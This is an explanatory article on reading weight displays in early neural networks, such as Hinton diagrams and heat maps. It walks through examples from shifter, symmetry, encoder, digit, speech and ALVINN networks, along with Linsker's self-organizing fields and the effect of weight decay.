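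Results from cat neurons are indirect evidence about how people read weights, but Kremkow and colleagues note that the illusion also depends on the background in this way. Replacing the grey with white, perhaps to save ink, makes the white squares invisible and removes the protection against the illusion. That protection may also be weaker in a crowded diagram, where a white square can have large black neighbours on every side and very little grey around it.

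### The order of rows and columns

A drawing with correctly sized squares can still mislead if the squares are in the wrong places. The simplest such error is swapping rows and columns. The SciPy Cookbook code draws a matrix as it would appear in a printed table, but the later Matplotlib code runs the first index across the page, which turns rows into columns. It would draw the symmetry network's two rows of six squares as two columns of six. The swap isn't noticeable in the demonstration because the matrix there is 20 by 20 and its weights are random.

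If the inputs form an image, the squares should be arranged in the same layout as its pixels. Deep Learning Tutorials explains that programs usually store an image as one long list of pixels, so they have to cut the list back into rows before drawing a unit's weights. Cutting it at the wrong width can produce a convincing false pattern. If an image is 28 pixels wide and the program cuts the list every 27, each row shifts one place to the right of the row above, and a vertical bar appears as a diagonal.

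The layout also shows whether a unit's large weights come from one part of the image. One of Hinton's University of Toronto slides, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, shows units that connect to every pixel but have learned mostly local features. Such a feature would be hard to recognize in a single row of squares, because a patch of 5 by 5 pixels from an image 16 pixels wide would become five short runs separated by gaps of 11 squares.

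Hidden units have no natural order, because swapping two of them, together with all their connections, does not change what the network does. Many inputs, such as words or types of object, have no natural order either. Whoever draws the matrix can then choose the order, and that choice can create or hide a pattern. Here are the signs of the weights from four inputs, a to d, to four hidden units.

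| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | + | − | + | − |
| Unit 2 | − | + | − | + |
| Unit 3 | + | − | + | − |
| Unit 4 | − | + | − | + |

Putting unit 3 after unit 1 and input c after input a gives a different picture of the same network.

| | a | c | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | + | + | − | − |
| Unit 3 | + | + | − | − |
| Unit 2 | − | − | + | + |
| Unit 4 | − | − | + | + |

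The first version is a chequerboard, and the second shows two groups of units with opposite weights. If the inputs are words in no particular order, the second is more useful because the chequerboard was an accident of the order. But if the inputs are four points along a line, the alternation is real and the second version hides it. *Semiology of Graphics* (Bertin, 2011) calls a table meant for this kind of rearrangement a "reorderable matrix".

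For larger matrices, a clustering program can arrange the rows and columns. It measures how similar each pair of rows is, for instance by the angle between them, and places similar rows next to each other. It then does the same for the columns. If it reorders the hidden units in one grid, it must reorder them the same way in the grid for the next layer. Otherwise, a reader who looks up a unit's outgoing weights will find those of another unit.

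Sorting also produces patterns of its own. The first hidden unit's weights in the symmetry network, sorted from lowest to highest, are −14.2, −7.2, −3.6, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2. Folding this row at the middle still puts each square on one of the same size and opposite colour, but the match no longer shows that mirror-image inputs have opposite weights. Any three pairs of opposite weights would line up this way after sorting, whichever inputs they belonged to.

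Clustering can also make random weights look structured. Twenty rows of random numbers form 190 pairs, and some will be fairly similar by chance. Clustering places these similar rows side by side, creating patches of white and black that look like groups. A good check is to shuffle the weights at random, cluster them again and compare the two drawings. If the patches in the shuffled matrix are just as clear, those in the original are not evidence of structure.

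### Squares or a heat map?

A heat map fills each cell with a colour or shade that shows the weight. When the weights differ greatly in size, the small ones are harder to see in a heat map than in a Hinton diagram. The earlier matrix, with its outlier of 16, could be drawn on a grey scale with 127 steps from mid-grey to black and 127 from mid-grey to white. The weight of −0.25 would then be only two steps from mid-grey, which nobody would notice. In a Hinton diagram with cells 20 pixels wide, the same weight is a black square 2.5 pixels across, which is small but visible.

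Heat maps are better when the cells are small. If squares have whole-pixel sides, a cell 10 pixels wide allows ten sizes of square, but a cell 2 pixels wide allows only two, so every weight has to appear as a full cell, a quarter of a cell or nothing. A heat map can show all its shades even in a single pixel. In the introduction to the gghinton package, Foster recommends heat maps for matrices larger than about 50 by 50, because plots of typical size then have only a handful of pixels for each element.

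The limit depends on cell size, so changing the layout can raise it. On a plot 500 pixels wide, the 9 by 256 matrix in Hinton's digit network would have cells about 2 pixels wide if drawn as one grid. If the same weights are drawn as nine 16 by 16 maps, arranged three by three, the plot is only 48 cells across and each cell is about 10 pixels wide.

When there are still too many weights to draw as squares, a grey scale keeps the old convention of white for positive and black for negative. Hinton finds grey-scale pictures of receptive fields less pretty than false-colour ones but much more informative. The weakness Koch described is that small positive and negative weights are hard to tell apart. This matters less when the inputs are pixels and neighbouring weights tend to be similar, because the reader is looking for gradual changes across the picture. Foster also recommends heat maps for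 this purpose.

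## What did the displays show in small networks?

In the small networks of the mid-1980s, Hinton diagrams mostly showed hidden units that had become detectors for one small pattern, with white squares for inputs in the pattern and black squares for inputs that counted against it. Some detectors recurred at several positions, some units seemed to do nothing, and drawings made during training showed the weights developing in stages. Researchers found most of this by eye. They measured how well whole networks performed, but rarely tested whether a single unit did what they inferred from its squares.

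### Detecting a shift

*Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986), a chapter by Hinton and Sejnowski in the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contains the most detailed reading of a display. Their shifter network had two rows of eight input units. For each example, a program turned on each unit in the first row with probability 0.3. It then copied the row into the second row, either unchanged or shifted one place to the left or right, with values wrapping around at the ends. The network received both rows and had to turn on the correct one of three output units, which stood for left shift, no shift and right shift.

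Direct connections from the inputs to the outputs can't do this. Suppose the no-shift output has a bias b and a weight from each of the 16 inputs, and take the eight examples in which exactly one unit in the first row is on and nothing shifts. Each input is on in exactly one of these examples, so the output's total inputs for all eight add up to

8b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₆.

With the same eight first rows and a right shift, each input is again on in exactly one example, so the sum is the same. But the output should be on in every example of the first set and off in every example of the second. Its total input would therefore have to be higher throughout the first set, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

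The shifts differ in which inputs are on together, so the network needed hidden units that detect pairs. Eight positions and three shifts give 24 informative pairs. The network also had 24 hidden units, but the training rule did not assign a pair to each one.

Hinton and Sejnowski drew each hidden unit as a panel of 20 squares. A square at the top left shows the threshold, three more in the top row show the weights to the outputs, and two rows of eight at the bottom show the weights from the inputs. Unlike the self-similar display, the panels have no places for the other hidden units, because the hidden units were not connected to one another.

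The unit at the top left of the figure is the easiest to read. It responds best when the fourth unit in the first row and the fifth unit in the second row are both on, and it supports the right-shift output. Its negative weights make it less likely to turn on when those two inputs are on for a reason other than a right shift. If nothing has shifted, for example, the fifth unit in the second row can be on only when the fifth unit in the first row is on too. A black square, or negative weight, for that first-row unit would therefore keep the top-left unit off in many misleading cases.

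Another kind of detector appeared several times. It has two large black squares, one above the other, with smaller white squares on either side, and it supports the no-shift output. A reader might expect the opposite, two white squares one above the other, since matching inputs suggest that nothing has moved. Hinton and Sejnowski considered the version with black squares more discriminating, and the probabilities bear them out. With no shift, two inputs in the same column are both on 30 percent of the time. With either shift they are both on 9 percent of the time, by coincidence. If all three shifts are equally common, finding both inputs on makes the probability of no shift

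0.30 / (0.30 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.625.

The detector with black squares responds best when an input in the first row is off, its two neighbours are on, and the input below it is off. A shift in either direction would have copied one of the neighbours into the lower position and turned that input on, so this pattern proves that nothing has shifted.

The reverse pattern, in which two inputs are on and their neighbours are off, would be just as conclusive. At these probabilities, it is also more than twice as common in the first row, occurring 14.7 percent of the time compared with 6.3 percent for the gap. The squares show how the no-shift detectors work, but not why training produced this kind.

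### Copies and idle units

Each copy of the no-shift detector was at a different position. The hidden units weren't connected, so one detector couldn't keep another away from its position by inhibiting it. Hinton and Sejnowski concluded that the training rule itself spread the detectors out, which makes sense because a second detector at the same position would do less to reduce the error.

The picture supports this more strongly if there are more copies. Four detectors placed at random among eight positions would all land in different places 41 percent of the time, so four copies would be weak evidence. Six would do so only 8 percent of the time. A better test would be to train many networks and count how often two copies share a position, but the chapter describes only one network.

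Most of the working units had also become localized, with their large weights concentrated in a few neighbouring columns. The task favoured this because an input in one row is informative only about the same column or the next one in the other row. The design didn't impose it, since each hidden unit received all 16 inputs.

Five of the 24 hidden units seemed to do very little. Hinton and Sejnowski reasonably took this as a sign that the weights were not the best possible, but they judged the units idle from the drawing. They could have tested whether the units were idle by removing all five and measuring the accuracy again. A drop would have shown that several small weights together had an effect that was not obvious in the drawing.

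Hinton and Sejnowski tested the whole network after 9,000 learning cycles. Its accuracy depended on how many units in the first row were on.

| Units on in the first row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% | 66% |

Guessing would give 33 percent. Some examples are ambiguous, but too few to explain the errors. If the first row is all on or all off, every shift gives the same second row, and if its units alternate between on and off, left and right shifts look the same. With any other first row, only one answer is correct. Of the 768 possible combinations of first row and shift, a perfect observer would get 762 right on average.

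The network was right only half the time when a single unit was on, even though such examples are never ambiguous. This is probably because only one informative pair is on in each of them. If no hidden unit detects that pair, the network has little evidence to use, whereas several detectors can respond to an example with four or five units on. The test results agree with the drawing to this extent, since a network with idle units and several detectors of one kind would be expected to miss some pairs.

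The detectors also appeared in a later run with a different training method. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026) is an online collection of 53 problems from Hinton's papers, reprogrammed to run on a laptop. In cybertronai's *Shifter / shift-direction inference*, 24 hidden units again learned the three shifts, using contrastive divergence, a faster approximation to Boltzmann learning. The network was right in 92.3 percent of the 768 cases, and its accuracy ranged from 58.3 to 98.8 percent depending on how many units were active, from one to seven. It had trained on the same cases, so these figures don't measure how well it would do on new ones.

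A program, rather than a reader, picked out the clearest detector in this rerun. The detector's strongest pair of weights came from the third unit in the first row and the second unit in the second row, which are on together after a left shift. Its weights to the three outputs were +6.09 for left shift, +0.13 for no shift and −5.60 for right shift. Other units had the same arrangement at other positions.

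Idle units are harder to confirm. cybertronai sorted the 24 hidden units by their largest output weight and got ten for no shift and seven for each of the other two. This doesn't show that all 24 were in use, because the rule puts every unit in some group, however small its weights are. Several units were clearly weaker than the rest, and at least one had faint, scattered weights and no clear preference. cybertronai left open whether such units are redundant or help with difficult patterns, and didn't try removing them.

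The slow training probably had more to do with the method than with the detectors. Galland and Hinton (1989), in *Discovering High Order Features with Mean Field Modules*, trained hidden units to tell left shifts from right shifts in only ten sweeps through 24 cases. Their method had no random switching, and their hidden units received connections only from inputs with fixed values. But their task was smaller and had no third category, so the two training times can't be compared directly.

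### Opposite signs about an axis

In a network that detects mirror symmetry, the negative weights (black squares) exactly cancel the positive weights (white squares) when the input is symmetric, whereas in the shifter they rule out rival explanations.

The six-input network in the first section had this arrangement along a line. Rumelhart and colleagues explained that the task requires hidden units because a single input alone is no evidence for or against symmetry. Only comparing an input with its mirror image is informative.

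Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton extended the task to two dimensions in their 1986 paper, *Learning symmetry groups with hidden units*. They trained a Boltzmann machine to identify whether the axis of symmetry in a pattern on a square grid was vertical, horizontal or diagonal. The weights of the hidden units became either symmetric about these axes, with equal values at mirror-image positions, or antisymmetric, with values of equal size but opposite sign.

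A grid of four cells shows how this helps. Suppose a hidden unit has weights of +1 from both cells on the left and −1 from both cells on the right, so that the weights are antisymmetric about the vertical axis and symmetric about the horizontal one. Lighting the top row gives a pattern with left-right symmetry, and the unit's total input is 1 − 1 = 0. Lighting the left column gives a pattern with top-bottom symmetry, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Any pattern with left-right symmetry gives zero, so a nonzero total rules that symmetry out. Lighting the right column gives −2, which can't turn this unit on but can turn on a second unit with the opposite signs, as in the six-input network.

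When Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton let the axes move, stripes and checkerboards appeared in the weights. A grid with a white half and a black half would no longer work, because it is antisymmetric about only one vertical line. If the axis moves one column, many mirror-image cells have weights of the same sign, which don't cancel.

Alternating columns of positive and negative weights solve this problem, for example with +1 in odd-numbered columns and −1 in even-numbered ones. A reflection about the line between columns 3 and 4 swaps 3 with 4, 2 with 5 and 1 with 6. Each pair contains an odd column and an even one, so the weights cancel. The same is true for a line between any two neighbouring columns, provided the grid has an even number of columns and wraps round at the edges. The table below shows how the three kinds of weights affect a symmetric pattern, if vertical and horizontal axes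 always run between cells and diagonal ones through their corners.

| Weights | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Diagonal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating columns | Cancel | Reinforce | Neither |
| Alternating rows | Reinforce | Cancel | Neither |
| Checkerboard | Cancel | Cancel | Reinforce |

A checkerboard unit therefore helps to tell a diagonal axis from the other two wherever the axis lies, and a striped unit helps to tell vertical from horizontal. The striped unit was useful for the patterns that gave zero, even though striped weights respond most strongly to a striped pattern, by the dot-product argument in the first section. Without this arithmetic, a reader could easily mistake the unit for a detector of stripes in the input.

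The opposite signs are the best-supported regularity in these displays, because the cancellation follows from the arithmetic and not from how the weights look. The one-dimensional solution is also easy to reproduce. In a rerun of the six-input task, cybertronai obtained weights in the ratio 1 : 1.994 : 3.969, almost exactly the original 1 : 2 : 4.

Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton also trained a network to distinguish a T from a C, and they described its solution as "less obvious". The letters have no single axis to suggest which squares a reader should compare. The symmetry displays were probably much easier to understand because a reader knew before looking where the matching weights should be. The T and C network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained was also easier to understand, because all its hidden units had to share the same nine weights. cybertronai trained 40 sets of shared weights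 for that version, and they included all three kinds of detector reported in the 1986 chapter.

### Stages of learning

To show how the weights developed, Ackley and colleagues drew their encoder after 4, 60 and 120 learning cycles. Each training example turned on one of the four visible units in the first group and the corresponding unit in the second. The two hidden units linking the groups have four combinations of on and off, so each of the four examples needed its own combination, or code.

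In each cycle, the program raised or lowered a weight by exactly 2, so no weight could be larger than 8 in the first drawing. The effect of a weight that size depends on the randomness of the units, which a number called the temperature controls. At the temperature of 10 used here,

probability of being on = 1 / (1 + e^(−total input / 10)).

A single input of −8 lowers a unit's chance of being on from 50 to 31 percent, so even these early weights had some effect. Most of them were negative. The units in each visible group had begun to inhibit one another, so usually only one unit per group was on. This reduces the 256 possible patterns of the visible units to 16 likely ones, but it doesn't make the two groups match.

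After 60 cycles, the hidden units had positive weights to some visible units. Corresponding units in the two visible groups had weights of the same sign and similar size, although the groups were not directly connected. But the first and fourth examples still shared a code, with negative weights to one hidden unit and positive weights to the other.

By 120 cycles, every example had its own code. The old conflict was still visible in the connection of −30 between the first and fourth units in the upper group. When one of these units is on, a weight of −30 lowers an even chance that the other turns on to about 5 percent. While the two shared a code, they came on together too often when the network ran freely, so the program kept lowering the weight between them in steps of 2, which takes at least 15 cycles to reach −30. The last drawing shows this weight as a large black square between two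 units that the training examples never turn on together, and the earlier drawing helps to explain why the square is so large.

Ackley and colleagues ran the task 250 times, and the network always found four separate codes. The median run took 110 cycles and the longest took 1,810, so the network in the drawings learned at a fairly typical speed. They report that the three stages occurred under a range of settings, but they don't count how many runs went through them. They describe the stages from observation and explain how the training rule would produce them.

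In cybertronai's *4-2-4 encoder*, learning often stopped at the second stage. Only 6 of 30 single attempts found four codes, and in the others at least two examples shared a code. Training for 800 rounds instead of 200 made no difference. cybertronai attributes the failures to contrastive divergence, which replaced the slower sampling of 1985. The lack of connections within the visible groups may also matter, because the rerun could not develop anything like the −30 connection that pushed the first and fourth units apart. Separating the two explanations would require changing the sampling and the connections one at a time.

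Ackley and colleagues tested the spacing of the codes more carefully in a larger encoder, with 40 visible units in each group and ten hidden units. They treated the ten weights from each visible unit as an arrow and measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of arrows, where 1 means the same direction. No two codes had a cosine above 0.73. When they shuffled the same weights at random as a control, many pairs had cosines of 0.8 or more. The spacing therefore came from how training had arranged the weights, not just from their sizes. Researchers from this period rarely compared a regularity in the weights with chance.

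### Family relations

The best-known weight figure of the period is in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and aunt, and had to name the relatives. Six hidden units encoded the 24 people, and Hinton drew the weights from the 12 English people above those from their Italian counterparts. Unit 1 mainly distinguished the two nationalities, unit 2 the generations and unit 6 the branches of the family. Hinton held back four of the 104 relationships for testing, and the network got all four right in one run and three in another. This shows that the network generalized, but not that these units were responsible. In cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, the same three features reappeared, but each was spread over two or more units. That rerun left out the weight decay Hinton had used to make the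 weights easier to interpret, but it also changed the hidden units and the error measure, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

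## What appeared when input weights were drawn as images?

The people in Hinton's family network had no natural order, so a reader had to look up which person each square belonged to. Images have a natural layout, and so do sounds when shown as a spectrogram, which plots the energy in each frequency band at each moment, with time running across and frequency running up. When researchers drew weights in these layouts, some units had templates of whole words or digits, and others had much smaller filters. A few patterns that seemed to come from visual experience also appeared in a network that had never received an image.

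### One template per digit

The digit network in Hinton's online lectures is the simplest case. Each output unit's map of weights is a template for a digit, and the network chooses the digit whose template has the highest total weight under the ink.

A network with a 3 by 3 image and two output units is enough to show how templates form. In this example, a 1 has ink in the middle column, and a 7 has ink in the top row and the right column. All weights start at zero. Training follows the rule from the lectures. After each image, the weights from the inked cells increase by 1 for the correct unit and decrease by 1 for the unit the network chose.

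The first image is a 1. Both totals are zero, and the tie happens to go to 7. The rule raises the middle column in the template for 1 and lowers it in the template for 7. The second image is a 7, which shares only the top middle cell with the 1. That cell makes the total +1 for the 1 unit and −1 for the 7 unit, so the network is wrong again. The rule lowers the five inked cells in the template for 1 and raises them in the template for 7, which gives these weights.

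| | Template for 1 | Template for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, +1 |
| Middle row | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 |
| Bottom row | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 |

The network now gets both images right, with scores of 2 to −2 for the 1 and 4 to −4 for the 7. When the answer is right, the rule adds and subtracts the same amount at the same weights, so the templates stop changing.

A 1 and a 7 both have ink in the top middle cell, so that cell doesn't help to tell them apart, and both templates are blank there. In the full-size network, the tail likewise doesn't help to tell a 9 from a 7. A template shows how a digit differs from the other digits, so it can look quite unlike the digit itself.

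Template matching is also rigid. Shifting the 1 right by one column puts its ink on three weights of −1 in the template for 1, so the network classifies it as a 7, with a score of 3 for 7 and −3 for 1. More training could correct this mistake, because only the 7 has ink in the top left corner, but there are other kinds of variation that no pair of templates can handle.

Suppose one output unit should win for a vertical stroke in any column of a 3×3 grid, and the other for a horizontal stroke in any row. The three vertical strokes together cover each of the nine cells once, as do the three horizontal ones, so each unit's totals add up to the same sum for both sets. The vertical unit therefore can't have the higher total on every vertical stroke and the lower total on every horizontal one. Direct connections failed in the shifter task for the same reason.

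Hidden units solve the problem by detecting parts. A threshold unit with weights of +1 from the left column and a bias of −2.5 turns on for a vertical stroke in that column, because its total is 0.5. A horizontal stroke crosses the column only once, so the total is −1.5 and the unit stays off. Three such units, one per column, can all support the vertical output. Hinton likewise concludes that a network has to learn the features that make up real digits, because handwriting varies in too many ways for one template per digit.

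### Filters for a rising tone

Plaut and Hinton used artificial sounds whose two classes differed in only a few cells, which could be almost anywhere. The network had to decide whether a track of energy stayed level or rose through two frequency bands before levelling off. A track could start at any of five moments. A level track could lie in any of the six bands, and a rising one had to end in one of the top four, so there were 30 level tracks and 20 rising ones. The program gave cells on the track a value of 0.4 and all others 0.1, then added random noise.

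A rising track and a level one that start together and end in the same band differ only at the first two moments. Each track has two cells that the other lacks. A simple filter for this pair would have white squares on the rising track's two cells, black squares on the level track's two, and nothing elsewhere. With weights of +1 and −1 and no noise, its weighted sum would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the rising track and −0.6 for the level one.

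Noise in the sounds sometimes gave the two cells of the rise less combined energy than the two competing cells. Plaut and Hinton calculated that this would happen about 1.2 percent of the time, so no network could be right every time.

Plaut and Hinton's network had 24 hidden units, each with a weight from all 54 inputs. They first trained it on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, and it learned accidental patterns in the noise that did not help with new examples. Images of that network's weights would presumably have shown these patterns alongside the real differences. They then generated a new example every time, 250,000 in all, and the network reached 97.8 percent accuracy. They considered this better than a person could do with elaborate reasoning, and probably close to the best possible. Very slight weight decay shrank the weights that were not useful, which made the filters easier to read.

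In the filters that supported the "rising" answer, the large weights were mostly where a rising track differs from a level one. Together these filters covered every frequency and starting time. Each filter covered several tracks, and the filters overlapped so that each track had several. The 24 hidden units would have been enough for a separate detector for each of the 20 rising tracks.

The filters probably overlap partly because of noise. If each of 20 separate detectors responded wrongly to 1 percent of level tracks, and these errors were independent, about 18 percent of level tracks would set off at least one detector. An output unit that combines overlapping filters can instead respond only when several of them do.

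Plaut and Hinton called the set an "ecology", in which each filter fills a niche that the others leave. They reasoned that the best set is the one for which some choice of output weights gives the right answer most often, so the best value of each weight depends on every other weight, both in the filters and at the output. Training finds such a set numerically. They thought it would be very hard to work one out by analysis, even for somebody who knew exactly how the sounds had been generated.

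This is a good explanation of why filters should complement one another. Once one filter has removed an error, that error no longer drives another filter towards the same job. It is less certain that these particular filters divided the work so neatly, because Plaut and Hinton printed only some of them and did not remove a filter to see which tracks the network then got wrong. Their argument is still a reason not to assume that the network ignores part of the input when one filter is blank there, since another filter may cover it.

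Only the reader needs the grid of time and frequency. Plaut and Hinton pointed out that a network that starts with small random weights and connects every hidden unit to every cell would learn just as well if the cells were shuffled in a fixed way beforehand. They saw this as a weakness, since such a network has to search through a huge number of useless filters and needs a lot of data. But it helps a reader interpret the weight images. Nothing in the network favoured neighbouring cells, so if the large weights lie close together, the training sounds must be the cause.

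### An edge network without edge detectors

Plaut and Hinton's second network received a 15 by 15 image containing one straight, slightly blurred edge, with a random contrast between its dark and light sides. It had 36 output units, each for a different combination of the edge's angle and its distance from the centre. An edge activated several neighbouring output units to different degrees, which located it more precisely than a single unit could. All the information had to pass through 18 hidden units, which they compared to the optic nerve.

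After long training, the network was almost perfect. In the weight images, many hidden units had a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, like the receptive fields of ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. The hidden units did not look like edge detectors. Each edge activated many hidden units, each of which helped to detect many edges.

The 3 by 3 unit from the first section, with its white centre and black surround, shows how such a unit can help. Without the bias, its sum was zero for uniform light and 1.5 when the left and middle columns were lit, which puts an edge just to the right of the centre. If the edge moves one column to the left, the centre is dark and the sum is −1.5. The sign of the sum therefore shows whether the centre is just on the light or the dark side of an edge. Turning the grid by 90 degrees changes neither sum, so one unit can't determine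 the edge's angle, but several units with different centres can do so together.

The fields in the trained network were much larger than this and spread over the whole image. Plaut and Hinton explained that each image contained only one edge, so there was no reason to ignore evidence from any part of it. If the images had contained several edges, distant evidence could have come from a different edge, and the fields might well have been smaller.

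### Real speech and blurred templates

Lang, Waibel and Hinton (1990), in *A Time-Delay Neural Network Architecture for Isolated Word Recognition*, used recordings of 100 people saying the letters B, D, E and V in an office. The letters' names all end in the same vowel and are easy to confuse. Human listeners identified 94 percent correctly. In the first experiments, each input was a short section of a recording around the start of the vowel, divided into 16 frequency bands and 12 time frames.

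Lang and colleagues' simplest network connected the 192 inputs directly to four output units and got 86 percent of the test words right. Its four weight images were templates, like those for the digits, and the researchers could match many of the squares to known features of speech. All four templates changed near the ninth frame, where the vowel usually began. The D template had white squares in the high frequencies around that point, matching the burst of energy that starts the vowel in "dee". The V template had white squares in the highest band before the vowel, matching the hiss of the consonant. The E template had black squares in the two lowest bands at the start, because voicing before the vowel is evidence against an E.

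The templates for B and E also had a sloping pattern in the middle frequencies. It corresponds to a rise in the second formant, one of the bands of strong energy that give a vowel its character. The presence or absence of this rise helped the network tell B from E. The D template had only small weights in that region. Lang and colleagues took this to mean that the rise was little help in identifying a D. As with the digits, a small weight doesn't show that the sound has no energy there.

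In the next network, Lang and colleagues added eight hidden units, each connected to the whole input. Four became templates for the four words, another became a second template for D, and the other three responded to pairs of words (B or D, B or E, and E or V). None picked out local features, as hidden units are supposed to. Connecting hidden units to three frames at a time forced them to use local evidence, but the best score was 89 percent with either design, so whole templates were good enough for these four words.

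The templates handled timing badly. If a burst can fall in the eighth, ninth or tenth frame, a template fixed to the grid needs white squares in all three, and noise in the two frames without the burst then counts as much as the burst. Lang and colleagues solved this by giving each output unit several copies with the same weights, each covering a different group of five frames. The weight images became sharper, showing the burst in D and the rise in B at definite positions in time. The old templates had smeared them over two or three frames because the alignment of the recordings varied.

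On the same 100 test words, the new network made nine errors and the old one made 14, a difference too small to prove much. Complete recordings, which averaged 1.1 seconds, gave clearer evidence. On these, the fixed-template network's best score fell to 61 percent, while a larger network with shifting copies reached 92 percent.

In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) applied the same design to the consonants B, D and G in Japanese words. Their network recognized 98.5 percent of the test sounds, compared with 93.7 percent for the best version they tried of the standard statistical method. Each of the eight hidden units in the network's first layer had 48 weights, one for each of 16 frequency bands in each of three frames. Waibel and colleagues drew these weights as small grids of white and black blobs.

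They compared the drawings with the units' activity on particular recordings, which few people who interpreted weights had done before. They interpreted unit 4's weights as detecting a second formant that starts near 1,600 hertz and falls or rises, and unit 3's as detecting one that starts near 1,800 hertz and stays steady or falls slightly. In a recording of "do", the second formant falls, and unit 4 was strongly active after the vowel began. In "da", the formant hardly falls, and unit 3 was more active instead. Later layers linked both patterns to the same answer, D.

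The two recordings support this interpretation, but Waibel and colleagues did not report how often it held across the 1,946 test sounds. "Falls or rises" is also a loose description, which suggests that the weights alone were not enough to determine what unit 4 detected.

Unit 1 shows why activity is worth checking. It marked the start of the vowel by turning off and was otherwise on, so somebody looking for a white pattern shaped like the start of a vowel would have missed it. The all-black unit in the T and C network also turned off to signal that part of a letter had appeared.

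### The same task with different roads

Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a network to steer a test vehicle along roads. Its input was a 30 by 32 camera image, an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder and one unit for the intensity of the road. It had 45 output units for steering directions. The training images were simulated, but the network could follow real roads under certain conditions. A later version used a single 30 by 32 image and only five hidden units, so five images could show all the weights from the input to the hidden layer.

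Pomerleau reported that the network developed dramatically different representations under different training conditions. Variation in road width could produce such a difference. If every training road has the same width, the position of one edge determines the position of the other, and a template for the whole road works well. If the width varies, the network has to locate the two edges separately, and whole-road templates would often fit badly. The network would be learning to steer in either case, but the weight images would look different because they would reflect the designer's choice of training roads as well as what steering requires.

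### Patterns without pictures

Centre-surround fields like those in the edge network can also develop without any images. In *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, Linsker (1986) described a network with several layers of cells in which these fields appeared, followed by cells that responded best to a particular orientation. Physiologists had found similar cells in the visual cortex. The network received no input from the environment, no part of it specified an orientation, and none of its rules was specific to vision.

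The network had no desired output either. Each cell received connections from a neighbourhood of the previous layer. A connection grew stronger when the cells at its two ends tended to be active together, a principle named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Activity in the first layer was random and unrelated from cell to cell. *Receptive Field and Feature Map Formation in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that the centre-surround fields were present after six layers and the oriented ones appeared in the seventh. It adds that, at that stage, Linsker calculated the average correlations that noise would produce and worked out the weights from those, instead of feeding in noise.

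The patterns come from the wiring. Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, derived them mathematically. In their version of the network, connections from the first layer to a second-layer cell become less likely with distance, following a bell curve of width σ. Two second-layer cells that are close together share many first-layer inputs, so their activities rise and fall together even though the inputs are pure noise. At a distance d, the number of shared inputs, as a fraction of its highest value, is

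e^(−d² / 2σ²).

This is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The correlation between the two cells falls off in the same way.

A third-layer cell collects signals from many of these second-layer cells. A weight w on one of its connections changes the weight on another, at distance d, in proportion to

(e^(−d² / 2σ²) + k) × w,

where k is a constant that sets how much correlation a connection needs in order to grow. With k = −0.2, the bracket is positive for distances up to about 1.8σ and negative beyond that. A positive weight therefore raises the weights near it and lowers those further away. Connections are densest in the middle of the neighbourhood, so weights there reinforce one another most. With suitable constants, the cell ends up with one sign in the centre and the other around it.

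Oriented cells develop in one further step. Linsker's *Perceptual Neural Organization* (1990) explains that cells with centre-surround fields pass on activity with a different set of correlations, which again depend on the distance between cells. Several patterns of weights can then grow at once, and under certain conditions the fastest-growing ones combine into an oriented pattern. Because the rules favour no direction, the orientation arises by chance. Changing the size of the neighbourhood and the amount of correlation a connection needs can produce another layer of centre-surround cells instead.

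An oriented weight image is weak evidence that a network has learned about edges from images. Linsker's review describes a 1973 model in which Christoph von der Malsburg trained a network on bars at many angles, and most cells came to prefer bars near one angle. Linsker's own network also developed cells that preferred an orientation, but it had no visual input.

Researchers can find out where a pattern comes from by changing the data or the wiring and training again. In ALVINN, different training conditions led to different representations, so the data mattered. Davey and colleagues kept noise as the input but changed the wiring, letting the density of first-layer cells vary with distance from the centre. The preferred orientations in the third layer then became biased towards lines pointing at the centre.

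The pattern could still be useful for seeing. Linsker noted that macaque monkeys have orientation-selective cells at birth, before any visual experience. He found that, under certain conditions, a rule of this kind also produces cells whose output carries as much information about their input as possible. If evolution produced wiring that leads to such cells, the wiring could suit the visual world before the individual animal has learned anything from seeing it.

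Every hidden unit in Plaut and Hinton's edge network received input from all 225 pixels, so its centre-surround fields must have come from the images and the task rather than from shared local wiring. They may reflect little more than the fact that neighbouring pixels usually had similar brightness. The rising-tone filters are better evidence of task-specific learning, since their large weights lay where the two kinds of track differed. In the time-delay networks, each first-layer hidden unit was limited by design to three frames, so it could detect only brief patterns. Its weights across the 16 frequency bands could take any form, and the formant detectors that Waibel and colleagues described depended on those weights.

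## Does a large square mean an important weight?

Most of these readings start with the large squares and pass over the small ones. Plaut and Hinton had a reason to expect this to work for their filters, which they had trained with weight decay. Each update shrank the weights by 0.001 percent, so useless weights faded while training kept pushing useful ones back up. Plaut and Hinton argued that the size of each weight would then show how important it was for the task. Hinton and Sejnowski had used weight decay for the same purpose in their 1986 chapter.

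The argument works well for telling useless weights from useful ones, but less well for ranking the useful ones. It can fail completely when inputs differ in scale or are correlated.

### What weight decay does

Let E be the network's error and dE/dw its slope, which is the rate at which the error rises as the weight w increases. With step size e and decay h, each training step changes the weight by

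change in w = −e (dE/dw) − hw.

Once the weight has settled, this change is zero, so

w = −(e/h) (dE/dw).

The size of a settled weight is therefore proportional to the slope at that point. The error would still fall a little if the weight grew, but decay cancels every increase. Plaut and Hinton also used momentum, which carries part of each change over to the next step. Momentum can alter the constant e/h, but it is still the same for every weight.

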